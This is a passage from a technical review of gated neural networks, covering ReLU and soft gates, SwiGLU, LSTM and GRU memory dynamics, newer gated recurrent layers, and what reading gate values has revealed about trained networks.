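# Gated and mixture-of-experts networks, and whether their piecewise structure makes them easier to explain

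## What a gate is and what makes a network piecewise

In a gated neural network, numbers computed from the input multiply other signals inside the network, setting how much of each signal gets through. The idea goes back at least to the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997, whose gates control what a memory keeps and drops. Mixture-of-experts models gate whole sub-networks, so only a few sub-networks run for each input. Many current language models also have thousands of small gates in each layer.

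Gating lets a network apply different computations to different inputs, which appeals to people who want to explain what the network did. If it processes French sentences with one set of parts and Python code with another, a list of the parts that ran should be a reasonable start on an explanation. How useful the list is depends on the kind of gate and on what "explanation" means.

### The parts of a network

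A neural network passes a vector (a list of numbers) through a series of layers. Most layers contain an affine map, which multiplies the vector x by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b, giving Wx + b. A sequence of affine maps is equivalent to a single affine map, so designers put a nonlinear function, called the activation function, between them. It usually acts on each number separately. The vectors in the middle of the network are its hidden states, and a unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of such a vector.

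Two nonlinear functions come up often. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most of these models are transformers, which keep one hidden vector per token and alternate between attention blocks and feed-forward blocks. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while feed-forward blocks process each token separately. A feed-forward block maps the token's vector to a wider one, applies an activation function and maps the result back down. Both kinds of block add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, so the final vector can be written as a sum of what each block added. *Understanding AI from the Inside*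 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, cites this additive structure as a reason transformers suit such research.

### Hard gates cut the input space into pieces

A gate is a factor, computed from the input, that multiplies another signal. The commonest activation function of the 2010s, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, already contains one. The usual definition is relu(z) = max(0, z). An equivalent way to write it is

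relu(z) = 1[z > 0] · z,

where 1[z > 0] equals 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. That first factor is a hard gate: it is exactly 0 or exactly 1, and it switches at a boundary.

For example, a network with two such units and a single number x as input can compute f(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 1). Below x = 0 both gates are shut and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first gate is open, and the output is x. Above 1 both are open, and the output is x − 2(x − 1), or 2 − x. The graph is flat, then rises, then falls, and each stretch is a straight line.

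The same thing happens in a ReLU network of any size. Once the gates are fixed, only affine maps remain, and these compose into a single affine map. The network is therefore piecewise linear (strictly, piecewise affine), meaning that its input space splits into finitely many pieces with one affine map on each. The activation pattern, which lists the open and shut gates, determines which map applies. Large networks can have far too many pieces to list, and counting them is a separate topic.

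"Regime" is a broader word for a set of inputs that follows one rule, different from the rule elsewhere. It can also mean a stretch of time, such as twenty steps during which a memory holds its contents before resetting.

The pattern can hold information that the output lacks. In the small network above, x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 both give an output of 0.5, but a small increase in x raises the output at x = 0.5 and lowers it at x = 1.5. This difference can be worked out from the gates and the weights, but not from the two outputs alone.

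### Soft gates and what a half-open gate means

A soft gate varies smoothly between 0 and 1. The standard one is the logistic gate, s(t(z − c)), where s is the sigmoid, c is the threshold and t is the sharpness. As t grows, the logistic gate approaches the hard gate everywhere except at the threshold, where it is 0.5 for any t.

| Sharpness t | Gate at z − c = 0.5 | Gate at z − c = −0.5 | Width of the band where the gate lies between 0.1 and 0.9 |
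|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1, to within 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.044 |

The last column matters most to anyone who wants to treat a soft gate as a switch. A sharp gate still has a band of intermediate values, though a narrower one, and how much that band matters depends on how many real inputs fall inside it. Training can also sharpen a gate without changing t, since multiplying all the weights and the threshold by ten has the same effect.

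Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, give one possible interpretation of the intermediate values. They treat a ReLU unit as a choice between two regions of input space. The output is z in one region and 0 in the other, and the unit picks the larger. They then suppose that the unit's input came from one of two cluster centres plus Gaussian noise, and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that it came from each cluster. With the noise variance set to 1, the probability of the "on" region is e^z/(e^z + e^0), which equals σ(z).

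Picking the more probable region recovers ReLU. Averaging the two outputs by their probabilities gives σ(z)·z + (1 − σ(z))·0, or z·σ(z), the activation function called SiLU or swish. As the noise variance shrinks to zero, the soft choice becomes the hard one. A unit that outputs the probability itself is a plain sigmoid, the kind of gate an LSTM uses. Balestriero and Baraniuk also added a parameter β, which corresponds to a sharpness of β/(1 − β). At β = 1 the choice is hard, at β = 1/2 it is the probabilistic version, and at β = 0 both regions get equal weight for every input, so the unit is linear.

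A soft gate preserves information about how close the input was to the boundary, which a hard gate discards. A gate value of 0.7 means a 70% probability only under the model's assumption that a layer's inputs come from two clusters. Outside the model, it is just a multiplier. The basic model also makes a separate assumption of this kind for each unit about the same input vector, and ordinary training does nothing to make any of these assumptions true.

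Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating*, extended the gate reading to most activation functions in common use. Their unit blends affine branches. With two branches it computes

y = g·(a₁x + b₁) + (1 − g)·(a₂x + b₂),

where g is a logistic gate on x. ReLU and SiLU then have the same two branches, x and 0, and differ only in sharpness, which is infinite for ReLU and 1 for SiLU. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, blends the constants +1 and −1 with sharpness 2. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, fits only approximately, with an error under 0.3%. Even the softmax fits: each of its outputs is a sigmoid gate whose threshold depends on all the other scores.

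To check this, Sabih and colleagues replaced the activation functions of trained networks with their gated equivalents, without retraining. ResNet-50, an image classifier built on ReLU, scored 80.35% before and after. A vision transformer with GELU dropped from 81.10% to 80.01% with two branches and lost nothing with three, on a smaller test set. For ReLU the gated form is algebraically exact, so the ResNet-50 score confirms little more than that the rewriting is correct. The three-branch GELU is still an approximation, with an error of about 0.04% after layer-by-layer tuning, so a test was needed to show that it was close enough to preserve accuracy. The paper also says that the gated form makes interpretation easier because each branch has a defined role. That is true of the activation function, but in a converted network the roles are the same for every unit with that function, so they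 don't show whether a unit has anything to do with French or Python.

### SwiGLU, a gate without linear pieces

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out a family of gated units in the transformer's feed-forward block. The trick is to apply two linear maps to the same input, not one, and multiply the results number by number. In the version named SwiGLU, one of the two goes through swish first:

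FFN(x) = (swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂, with swish(g) = g·σ(g).

Here ⊗ is the entry-by-entry product, and W, V and W₂ are the gate, up and down projections. Three matrices hold more parameters than two, so Shazeer cut the block's inner width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count the same. Log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, still fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer did not explain the improvement, attributing it to "divine benevolence".

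*Prox* (2026), a paper on making these blocks more efficient to run, describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted unit of its family and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among its users. New models were still using it in the autumn of 2026. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists it in Domyn Edge, a small model from October, and in the experts of Marin's 535-billion-parameter model from November.

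For one unit, let g be the gate input and u the value from the other map. The unit's output is σ(g)·g·u. Strictly, the soft gate is σ(g), but people also call the whole factor g·σ(g) the gate. That factor has no upper limit, and it falls as low as about −0.28 when g is negative.

SwiGLU has no exact linear pieces, and replacing its soft gate with a hard one would not create them. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, works through the hard-gated version, in which ReLU replaces swish. When a unit in that version is open, it multiplies two affine functions of x, which leaves an x² term, so the function has pieces with sharp boundaries but is quadratic on each one. SwiGLU's sigmoid removes the boundaries too. The resulting function is smooth and also analytic, and an analytic function that is affine on any patch, however small, is affine everywhere. So unless the weights happen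 to cancel, a SwiGLU block does not compute a single affine map on any patch.

Queiruga suspects that the x² term, which takes away the linear pieces, is also why SwiGLU works so well. When fitted to a smooth one-dimensional curve, the gated network's error fell with roughly the third power of the number of units (a measured exponent of −3.08), compared with the second power for an ordinary ReLU network (−2.13). These were shallow networks on toy problems, and the advantage disappeared on a dataset of California house prices.

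*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) works around this by freezing the swish factor at its value for one particular input, which leaves a linear map that reproduces the block's output for that input. The frozen map holds only for that input, whereas in a ReLU network the map for one input holds for the whole piece around it. For example, take a single unit where g and u both equal x, so that the output is x²·σ(x). At x = 2 the swish factor is 1.76, and both the real unit and the frozen map, 1.76x, give 3.52. At x = 3 the frozen map gives 5.28 and the real unit 8.57. Even at x = 2 the slopes differ, 1.76 for the frozen map against 3.94 for the real unit, because the frozen map ignores how the gate changes with x.

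### Three things an explanation can mean

People who say that gates explain a network may mean that gates show which part the network used, why it selected that part, or what that part did to the output. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others unanswered, and each requires different evidence.

With hard gates, recording the gate values for an input shows which units the network used, because removing every unit whose gate was 0 leaves the output for that input exactly the same. With soft gates, nearly every unit contributes a little, so someone has to choose a cut-off and test it by measuring how much the output changes when the units below it are removed. It also helps to record the product of each gate and the value it multiplies, not just the gate, since a fully open gate passes nothing when that value is zero.

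The trivial explanation for why the network selected a particular part is that z was above the threshold, but people want an explanation based on a property of the input. If a gate opens mostly on French text, that is a correlation, and the gate may be responding to accented letters. Changing one thing at a time would give better evidence. For example, researchers could remove the accents from French text and see whether the gate stays open, or add accents to English words and see whether it opens. Correctly predicting the gate's behavior on kinds of text that weren't used to form the hypothesis would be stronger evidence still.

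To find out what a part did to the output, someone has to intervene by forcing its gate shut or open and measuring what changes. In the two-unit network at x = 3, the first unit contributes 3 and the second −4, so the output is −1. Shutting the second gate raises the output to 3. Results from real networks are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues mention the hydra effect, in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that a researcher has knocked out, so a small change in the output does not prove that the part contributed nothing.

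Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims of this sort on six levels. The lowest level covers claims that a hidden state contains some information. The fifth requires that intervening on that information changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. The sixth requires the account to predict the results of interventions that weren't used to build it. The scale was made for features, meaning properties of the input that a network represents, but it suits gates just as well. Even a complete log of which gates opened is not enough by itself to support a claim at the upper levels.

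### When one unit stands for several things

A person learns little from the fact that unit 4,017 was on unless that unit stands for something. A monosemantic unit responds to one concept, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information, which people may not have a word for. Both kinds of unit can occur in the same network, as they did in the small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

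That paper is also the source of the leading explanation for polysemantic units, superposition, which means storing more concepts than there are dimensions by letting concepts share directions. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two concepts, each present (1) or absent (0), are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Then relu(h) recovers the first and relu(−h) the second, except when both are present and cancel out. If each concept appears independently in 1% of inputs, both are present in one input in 10,000. No purely linear readout can account for more than half of the variance of either concept, so in this example the hard gate makes the sharing workable.

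However, polysemantic units do not prove superposition. If two concepts lie along perpendicular axes, with one unit for each axis, rotating the concept directions by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both concepts. The directions are still perpendicular, and no information is lost.

The usual tool for separating shared directions is the sparse autoencoder, an additional network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a few active features, many of which a person can name. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a form that turns the hidden state x into c = relu(Mx + b), a much longer vector that is mostly zeros, and then reconstructs x as Mᵀc. The autoencoder is itself a hard-gated network, with one gate per feature. Its output should be treated with some caution, because Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved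 from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. They also warn that a network may not use a feature, even if someone has described it well.

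## How LSTM and GRU gates control memory

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. In the plain version, which has no gates, the state is

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b),

where x_t is the item at step t, and W, U and b are the same at every step. Everything the network retains about earlier items is in h_{t−1}, and all of it passes through U and tanh again at each step. LSTM and GRU networks add gates that set how much of the old state survives a step and how much new material enters.

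### The vanishing gradient

Training works backwards from an error to calculate its gradient, which is how much a small change in each earlier state would have altered the error. For a single unit connected to itself with weight w, every step back multiplies the gradient by w times the slope of the activation function. Over a hundred steps, a product of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its size, making learning from distant items impractically slow, while a product of 1.1 enlarges it almost 14,000 times and makes training unstable.

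Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, analyzed how gradients shrink in sigmoid units. A sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so the gradient shrinks whenever the weight w is below 4 in absolute value. Larger weights don't prevent this, because they push the unit onto the flat part of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows.

The gradient keeps its size only if the product is exactly 1 at every step. That requires a linear unit with a self-connection of weight 1, which copies its own value forward. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called this the constant error carousel. But the same incoming weight has to let a relevant item in at one step and keep irrelevant items out at later steps, and the outgoing weight has to release the stored value at some steps and hold it back at others. A fixed weight can't do both, so gates were originally added to provide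 a multiplier that depends on the context.

### One step of an LSTM

The 1997 network had an input gate and an output gate but no way to erase, so its memory could only add. It could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. On continuous streams with no marked endings, however, the memory could grow without limit until the network broke down, as Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, pointed out. Their remedy was the forget gate, and the version with all three gates is what people now mean by an LSTM:

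f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)  (forget gate)

i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)  (input gate)

o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o)  (output gate)

c̃_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t−1} + b_c)  (candidate)

c_t = f_t ⊗ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊗ c̃_t  (cell state)

h_t = o_t ⊗ tanh(c_t)  (hidden state)

The cell state c is the memory, and each of its entries is a cell with its own three gates. For example, a cell might hold 2.0 and have a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5, an output gate of 0.8 and a candidate value of −0.4. The forget gate shrinks the old value to 1.8, the input gate scales the candidate to −0.2, and the cell now holds their sum, 1.6. The rest of the network receives 0.8 × tanh(1.6), or about 0.74. If the output gate were 0, the cell would still hold 1.6, but the rest of the network would receive 0 from it.

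### One step of a GRU

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a simpler unit, later named the gated recurrent unit or GRU:

z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t−1} + b_z)  (update gate)

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t−1} + b_r)  (reset gate)

h̃_t = tanh(W_h x_t + U_h(r_t ⊗ h_{t−1}) + b_h)  (candidate)

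h_t = z_t ⊗ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊗ h̃_t  (hidden state)

If a unit holds 0.5, the update gate is 0.9, and the candidate is −0.4, the new value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.41. An update gate near 1 therefore means that the unit barely changes. Some papers and software libraries swap z and 1 − z, so readers need to know the convention to interpret a log of update gates. The reset gate acts earlier, when the candidate is computed. When it is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current item.

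De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification*, wrote the LSTM and GRU in one notation and found four differences. The GRU sets the candidate's weight to 1 minus the old state's weight, while the LSTM controls it with an independent input gate. The GRU also has a reset gate, which the LSTM lacks. Only the LSTM has an output gate and passes its memory through a tanh before output.

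Neither the LSTM nor the GRU is clearly better. De Carli and colleagues trained one set of weights to work under both sets of equations, froze the weights, and then let each unit learn its own blend of the two. In simulating an electronic circuit, the GRU version had an error of 3.94 millivolts, the LSTM version 3.71 and the blend 3.50. The blends differed from unit to unit with no common pattern.

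### How long a memory lasts

While the input gate is shut, the forget gate multiplies a cell's value by f at each step, so half of the value remains after ln 2/(−ln f) steps.

| Forget gate | Input to its sigmoid | Steps until half is left | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | practically none |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 693 | 90% |

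The last three gates would look almost identical on a heat map, but their memories differ in length by a factor of a hundred, so "nearly open" is too vague a description of a forget gate. The product of forget gates that scales the stored value also scales the gradient along the direct path through the cell state. A cell that keeps half of a value after 69 steps therefore keeps half of the gradient along that path.

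With the gates at their extremes, a single cell has four regimes:

| Regime | Forget gate | Input gate | New cell state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | 0 | c_{t−1} |
| Overwrite | 0 | 1 | c̃_t |
| Accumulate | 1 | 1 | c_{t−1} + c̃_t |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A GRU unit has only the first two behaviors, keeping its value and overwriting it, because its two weights always add up to 1. It can return to zero only by overwriting its value with a candidate of zero, and it can't accumulate values.

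### The cell state as a weighted sum

Substituting the cell equation into itself shows what the memory contains. Starting from an empty cell, after three steps,

c_3 = i_3 ⊗ c̃_3 + f_3 ⊗ i_2 ⊗ c̃_2 + f_3 ⊗ f_2 ⊗ i_1 ⊗ c̃_1.

An LSTM's cell state is a weighted sum of all candidates so far. Each candidate's weight is the input gate value at the step when it was added, multiplied by every forget gate value since. For example, a candidate added with an input gate of 0.8 and followed by two forget gates of 0.9 has a weight of about 0.65. In a GRU, the corresponding weights, including the starting state's, add up to 1, so its memory is a weighted average.

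This may not explain the memory, because each candidate depends on h_{t−1} and therefore on everything the network has read before. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested whether that dependence matters in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*. In one test, they replaced the candidate with a linear function of the current word alone and left the gates unchanged. In another, they removed the gates and kept the recurrent candidate.

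| Version | Perplexity, medium language model (lower is better) | Perplexity, large language model | Translation score, BLEU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 38.19 |
| Candidate from the current word only | 80.5 | 76.0 | 37.84 |
| Same, without the output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 | 38.36 |
| Candidate and all gates from the current word only | 83.3 | 82.9 | 36.98 |
| No gates | 140.9 | 126.1 | 26.52 |

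Simplifying the candidate hurt performance little or not at all, even though Levy and colleagues kept settings that other people had tuned for full LSTMs. Removing the gates hurt performance severely. On these tasks, and at the scale of 2018 models, the gated sum accounted for most of the LSTM's performance.

In the simplified network, each term of the sum belongs to one word, so the weights resemble attention weights, except that each cell has its own. But they don't isolate a word's effect. If the gates read the hidden state, changing one word can change the weights of the words after it and, through later forget gates, the weights of the words before it.

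### Deriving gates from changes of speed

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced gates to fix a training problem. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, arrived at much the same mechanism by requiring that if a family of networks can process a signal, it can also process the same signal slowed down.

Their derivation starts from a continuous-time version of the plain network:

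dh/dt = tanh(Wx + Uh + b) − h.

If the data arrive at α times the original speed, the right-hand side acquires a factor of α. Converting back to discrete steps gives

h_{t+1} = α tanh(W x_t + U h_t + b) + (1 − α) h_t.

This is no longer a plain recurrent network. It is a leaky one, which retains a share 1 − α of its state at each step and forgets over a time of about 1/α steps. Now let the speed vary. The constant α becomes the momentary speed of the signal, which nobody knows in advance, so the network has to estimate it from the data. Replacing α with a learned function g_t gives

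h_{t+1} = g_t ⊗ tanh(W x_t + U h_t + b) + (1 − g_t) ⊗ h_t.

That is a GRU without a reset gate, with g = 1 − z. Time never runs backwards, so g must be positive, and the conversion to discrete steps is accurate only if g is not much above 1. A sigmoid satisfies both conditions. The argument accounts for the forget and input gates, tied together as in a GRU, but not for the reset gate or the output gate. It also covers only signals that slow down, because if a signal speeds up too much, the network never receives some of the data.

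A gate value therefore corresponds to a length of time. A forget gate of 0.99 means g = 0.01 and a forgetting time of 100 steps, after which 37% of the memory is left. Tallec and Ollivier used this relationship to set the gates before training. The usual advice had been to start the forget gate's bias at 1 or 2, which gives forgetting times of about 4 and 8 steps. For data with dependencies up to T steps long, they instead drew a random number between 1 and T − 1 for each cell, used its logarithm as the forget gate's bias, and set the input gate's bias to the negative of that value. On most of their artificial tasks with long gaps, networks with this "chrono initialization" learned far better than those with the standard one. Where short dependencies dominated, it helped slightly or not at all.

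### Slow modes and other ways to remember

The forget gate's timescale describes one cell in isolation. In a network, cells also affect each other through the hidden state, so a memory can spread over many of them. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) studies the whole state through its Jacobian, the matrix that shows how a small change in each entry of the state affects every entry one step later. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which a change in one direction grows or shrinks per step. A direction with an eigenvalue near 1 is a slow mode, in which information persists.

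Can and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for large networks with random weights. As the weights feeding the GRU's update gates grow, the gates move towards 0 or 1, and more eigenvalues gather near 1. In the limit, the share of eigenvalues at exactly 1 equals the share of update gates at 1, because a unit whose update gate is 1 keeps its previous value. The LSTM's forget gate has the same effect. The GRU's reset gate and the LSTM's input and output gates mainly change the size of the largest eigenvalue, which affects whether the network is stable. These results describe networks before training and without a varying input, so they show what the gates make easy rather than what a trained network does.

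A GRU can also retain a value while overwriting its state at every step. *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (Jordan, Sokół and Park, 2019) showed that a single unit without input can settle at either of two stable values, which is enough to store one bit. In its continuous-time analysis, the update gate changes how fast the unit approaches those values but not where they are. For example, a unit with candidate tanh(2h) and an update gate of 0 overwrites itself at every step, yet a value of 0.96 persists indefinitely because tanh(2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.96. Telling whether overwriting erases a value or preserves it therefore requires the recurrent weights as well as the update gates.

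### Counting

In networks that store numbers with finite precision and take one step per symbol, the accumulate regime lets an LSTM cell act as a counter, an ability that GRUs lack (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018, *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*). When the forget and input gates are both at 1, a candidate near +1 or −1 raises or lowers the count. Closing only the input gate leaves the count unchanged, and closing both gates resets it to zero.

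A GRU's state is a weighted average of values between −1 and 1, so every count it stores must fit in that interval. With finite precision, it eventually runs out of distinguishable values. To count, it also needs gates at exact intermediate settings, which are harder to learn and maintain than settings at the extremes. For the same reason, a single LSTM cell can't count if its input gate is tied to its forget gate.

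To test whether training produces the counter, Weiss and colleagues trained ten-unit LSTM and GRU networks to recognize strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was reliable up to n = 256. The GRU began accepting strings with one b too many at n = 39, well within its training range. On 1,000 random test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. On a harder language with equal runs of a's, b's and c's, the scores were 98.6% and 86.9%.

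The counters were also visible in plots of the LSTM's cell state, where particular cells steadily rose and then fell. The GRU's state was much harder to interpret. But the LSTM's gates did not quite reach their extremes, so its counts drifted. In an example from Weiss and colleagues, a cell goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b, so after 100 of each it is off by one.

### Why LSTMs and GRUs have no exact linear regions

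Unlike ReLU networks, LSTMs and GRUs do not divide their input space into pieces with a single affine map on each. Sigmoid and tanh are analytic, as is any function built by adding, multiplying and composing them, so the argument that rules out linear pieces in SwiGLU also applies here.

Replacing the curves with straight segments doesn't restore the linear pieces, because the gate and the candidate are still multiplied. Suppose the gate is 0.25x + 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1, and the candidate is x, cut off at −1 and 1. Between x = −1 and x = 1, neither has reached its limit, and their product is the curve 0.25x² + 0.5x. Between 1 and 2, the candidate stays at 1, and the product is the straight line 0.25x + 0.5. Above 2, the gate also stays at 1, and so does the product. The product is affine only where at least one factor has saturated, meaning it has reached a limit and stopped changing.

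If nothing saturates, the polynomial degree grows with each step. After the first step, the cell state is quadratic in the input. The output gate multiplies it by another affine function, so the hidden state is cubic. This makes the gates and the candidate cubic at the second step, so the cell state can reach degree 6, and it can reach degree 18 after the third. By contrast, a recurrent network that uses ReLU and no gates is piecewise linear however long it runs. According to Weiss and colleagues, it can count using two units per counter, but it is notoriously hard to train.

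A piecewise description can still approximate an LSTM well if the gates are close enough to 0 or 1. The gate settings then select a regime for each cell, in which the new cell state is the old one, the candidate, their sum or zero. The result is nearly affine in the input only if each tanh is also either close to zero, where it is almost a straight line, or close to its limits, where it is almost constant. The input must also be far enough from any threshold that a small change doesn't move a gate.

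How close to 1 a forget gate must be to count as "open" depends on the length of the sequence. If a cell adds 1 at every step with a forget gate of 0.99, treating the gate as fully open gives an expected count of 100 after 100 steps. The true value is about 63, and the cell can never exceed 100 however long it runs. The forget gate has to stay above about 0.9995 for a stored value to lose less than 5% over 100 steps. A cut-off of 0.9 or 0.99 may therefore be adequate over one step but cause large errors over a paragraph of text.

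### Gated recurrent layers in 2025 and 2026

Classic LSTMs and GRUs are still used for physical systems and time series. De Carli and colleagues describe them as the two most widely adopted recurrent networks for modeling nonlinear systems from data. In language models, newer gated layers have replaced them, mainly because the old gates depend on h_{t−1}. Each step must wait for the previous one to finish, so training can't take advantage of hardware that could process a whole text in parallel.

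*Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) removes the gates' dependence on the previous state. Its minimal GRU, minGRU, computes the update gate and the candidate from the current item alone. The reset gate then has nothing to act on, so minGRU omits it, along with the tanh. The result is a running weighted average, which a computer can evaluate in parallel. Levy and colleagues had already tried a similar simplification of the LSTM, shown in the table row where the candidate and all gates depend only on the current word. It made little difference to the medium language model, but the large one did noticeably worse. To recover the missing context, minGRU stacks layers.

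This makes a single layer easier to interpret, since each gate is a function of one vector. But in the second layer and above, that vector already contains information from earlier items, so the gates still depend on context through it.

The xLSTM, which Beck and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps more of the original design. Its input and forget gates are exponentials instead of sigmoids. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives the equations of its scalar version, sLSTM, in which a second running sum, the normalizer n, tracks the total weight:

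c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t c̃_t,  n_t = f_t n_{t−1} + i_t,  h_t = o_t ⊗ c_t/n_t.

Dividing by n turns the memory into a weighted average, and an exponential input gate has no upper limit. Suppose a cell stores one item with an input gate of e² (about 7.4) and then another with a gate of e⁶ (about 403). Even with the forget gate at 1, the new item makes up 98% of the average. An ordinary LSTM can't do this without lowering its forget gate, because its input gate never exceeds 1.

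The matrix version, mLSTM, replaces each cell's single number with a d × d matrix C:

C_t = f_t C_{t−1} + i_t v_t k_tᵀ.

Here v is a value to store and k is its key, a vector that serves as the value's address. Multiplying C by a query vector q retrieves the values whose keys resemble q. The gates no longer depend on the previous hidden state, so training can run in parallel. *gLSTM* (2025) notes that Beck and colleagues' follow-up model uses only mLSTM blocks.

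| Layer | Gates | Do the gates read the previous hidden state? | What one forget or update gate scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | forget, input, output | yes | one number |
| GRU | update, reset | yes | one number |
| minGRU | update | no | one number |
| sLSTM | forget, input, output | yes | one number |
| mLSTM | forget, input, output | no | a whole matrix |

Unrolling an mLSTM gives the same products of gates as before, but each stored value also has a weight for how well its key matches the query. One forget gate fades everything in the matrix at the same rate, so you can't tell from the gate values alone which item the layer retrieved. To avoid overflow, the software also rescales both exponential gates at every step so that the larger of two competing terms becomes 1, as the equations in *gLSTM* show. A logged input gate of 1 may therefore mean only that the new item outweighed the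 scale carried over from the past.

The mLSTM is close to gated linear attention, a family of layers that store key-value pairs in a matrix and multiply it by a decay gate at each step. Sources disagree about how well the xLSTM branch performs. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites work by Beck and colleagues showing that xLSTM scales competitively with transformers. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), a survey, left xLSTM and other designs out of its main comparison, usually for lack of space and because competing designs had outperformed them.

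Many recent language models mix such layers with ordinary softmax attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studied these hybrids with two types of recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. In these models, softmax attention looked up earlier information, but the recurrent layers helped build the query that determined what it looked up. A recurrent layer can therefore affect which fact the model retrieves even when that fact is not in the layer's own memory.

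## What reading LSTM and GRU gates has explained

Researchers have tried to explain trained LSTMs and GRUs by reading single cells and their gates, by tracing an output back through the gates to the input words, and by studying how the whole hidden state changes. The last approach has produced the most complete explanations, and it mostly doesn't use gate values. Gates have been most useful for explaining why a network kept something in memory, and the best example involves three units out of 1,300.

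### Cells that a person can read

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. They colored the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell started high after each line break and decayed with every character, so it tracked the length of the line. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments or inside the parentheses of an "if" statement. Training propagated errors back over only 100 characters, yet the quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters.

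Such readable cells are a small minority, about 5% by an informal estimate for character-level networks of this kind. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, point out that nobody had shown how these cells combine to produce a prediction. Even if a cell is on inside quotations, the network may not use it to decide when to close them.

All these examples come from the cell state, but Karpathy and colleagues also examined the gates. They counted how often each gate was below 0.1 (nearly shut) or above 0.9 (nearly open). Several forget gates were nearly open almost all the time, and the researchers describe the cells with these gates as nearly perfect integrators. No forget gate stayed shut throughout, and no output gate stayed open or shut throughout. Most gates in the first layer took intermediate values, which the researchers struggled to explain.

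A cut-off of 0.9 is too low to identify an integrator, though. To keep half of a value through that 230-character quotation, the forget gate has to average about 0.997, unless input from the hidden state keeps refreshing the cell.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a single unit whose value indicated whether a review was positive or negative. They had trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. A threshold on that unit's final value classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

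When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at +1 or −1, the network generated positive or negative reviews, respectively, although some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences. This intervention is better evidence than a colored plot. But it concerns the contents of the memory and does not explain how the gates pick out a positive phrase or preserve the running estimate. It also leaves the other 4,095 units unexplained.

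### How one LSTM remembers whether a subject is plural

In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", not the nearer noun, "car". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how a network trained on Wikipedia produces the right verb form. The network had two layers of 650 units and no special training on agreement. The researchers switched off each of the 1,300 units in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

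| Test sentences | Whole network | With one unit off |
|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, plural noun before the verb | 87.2% | 54.2% (unit 988) |
| Same, with an adverb added | 91.2% | 54.0% (unit 988) |
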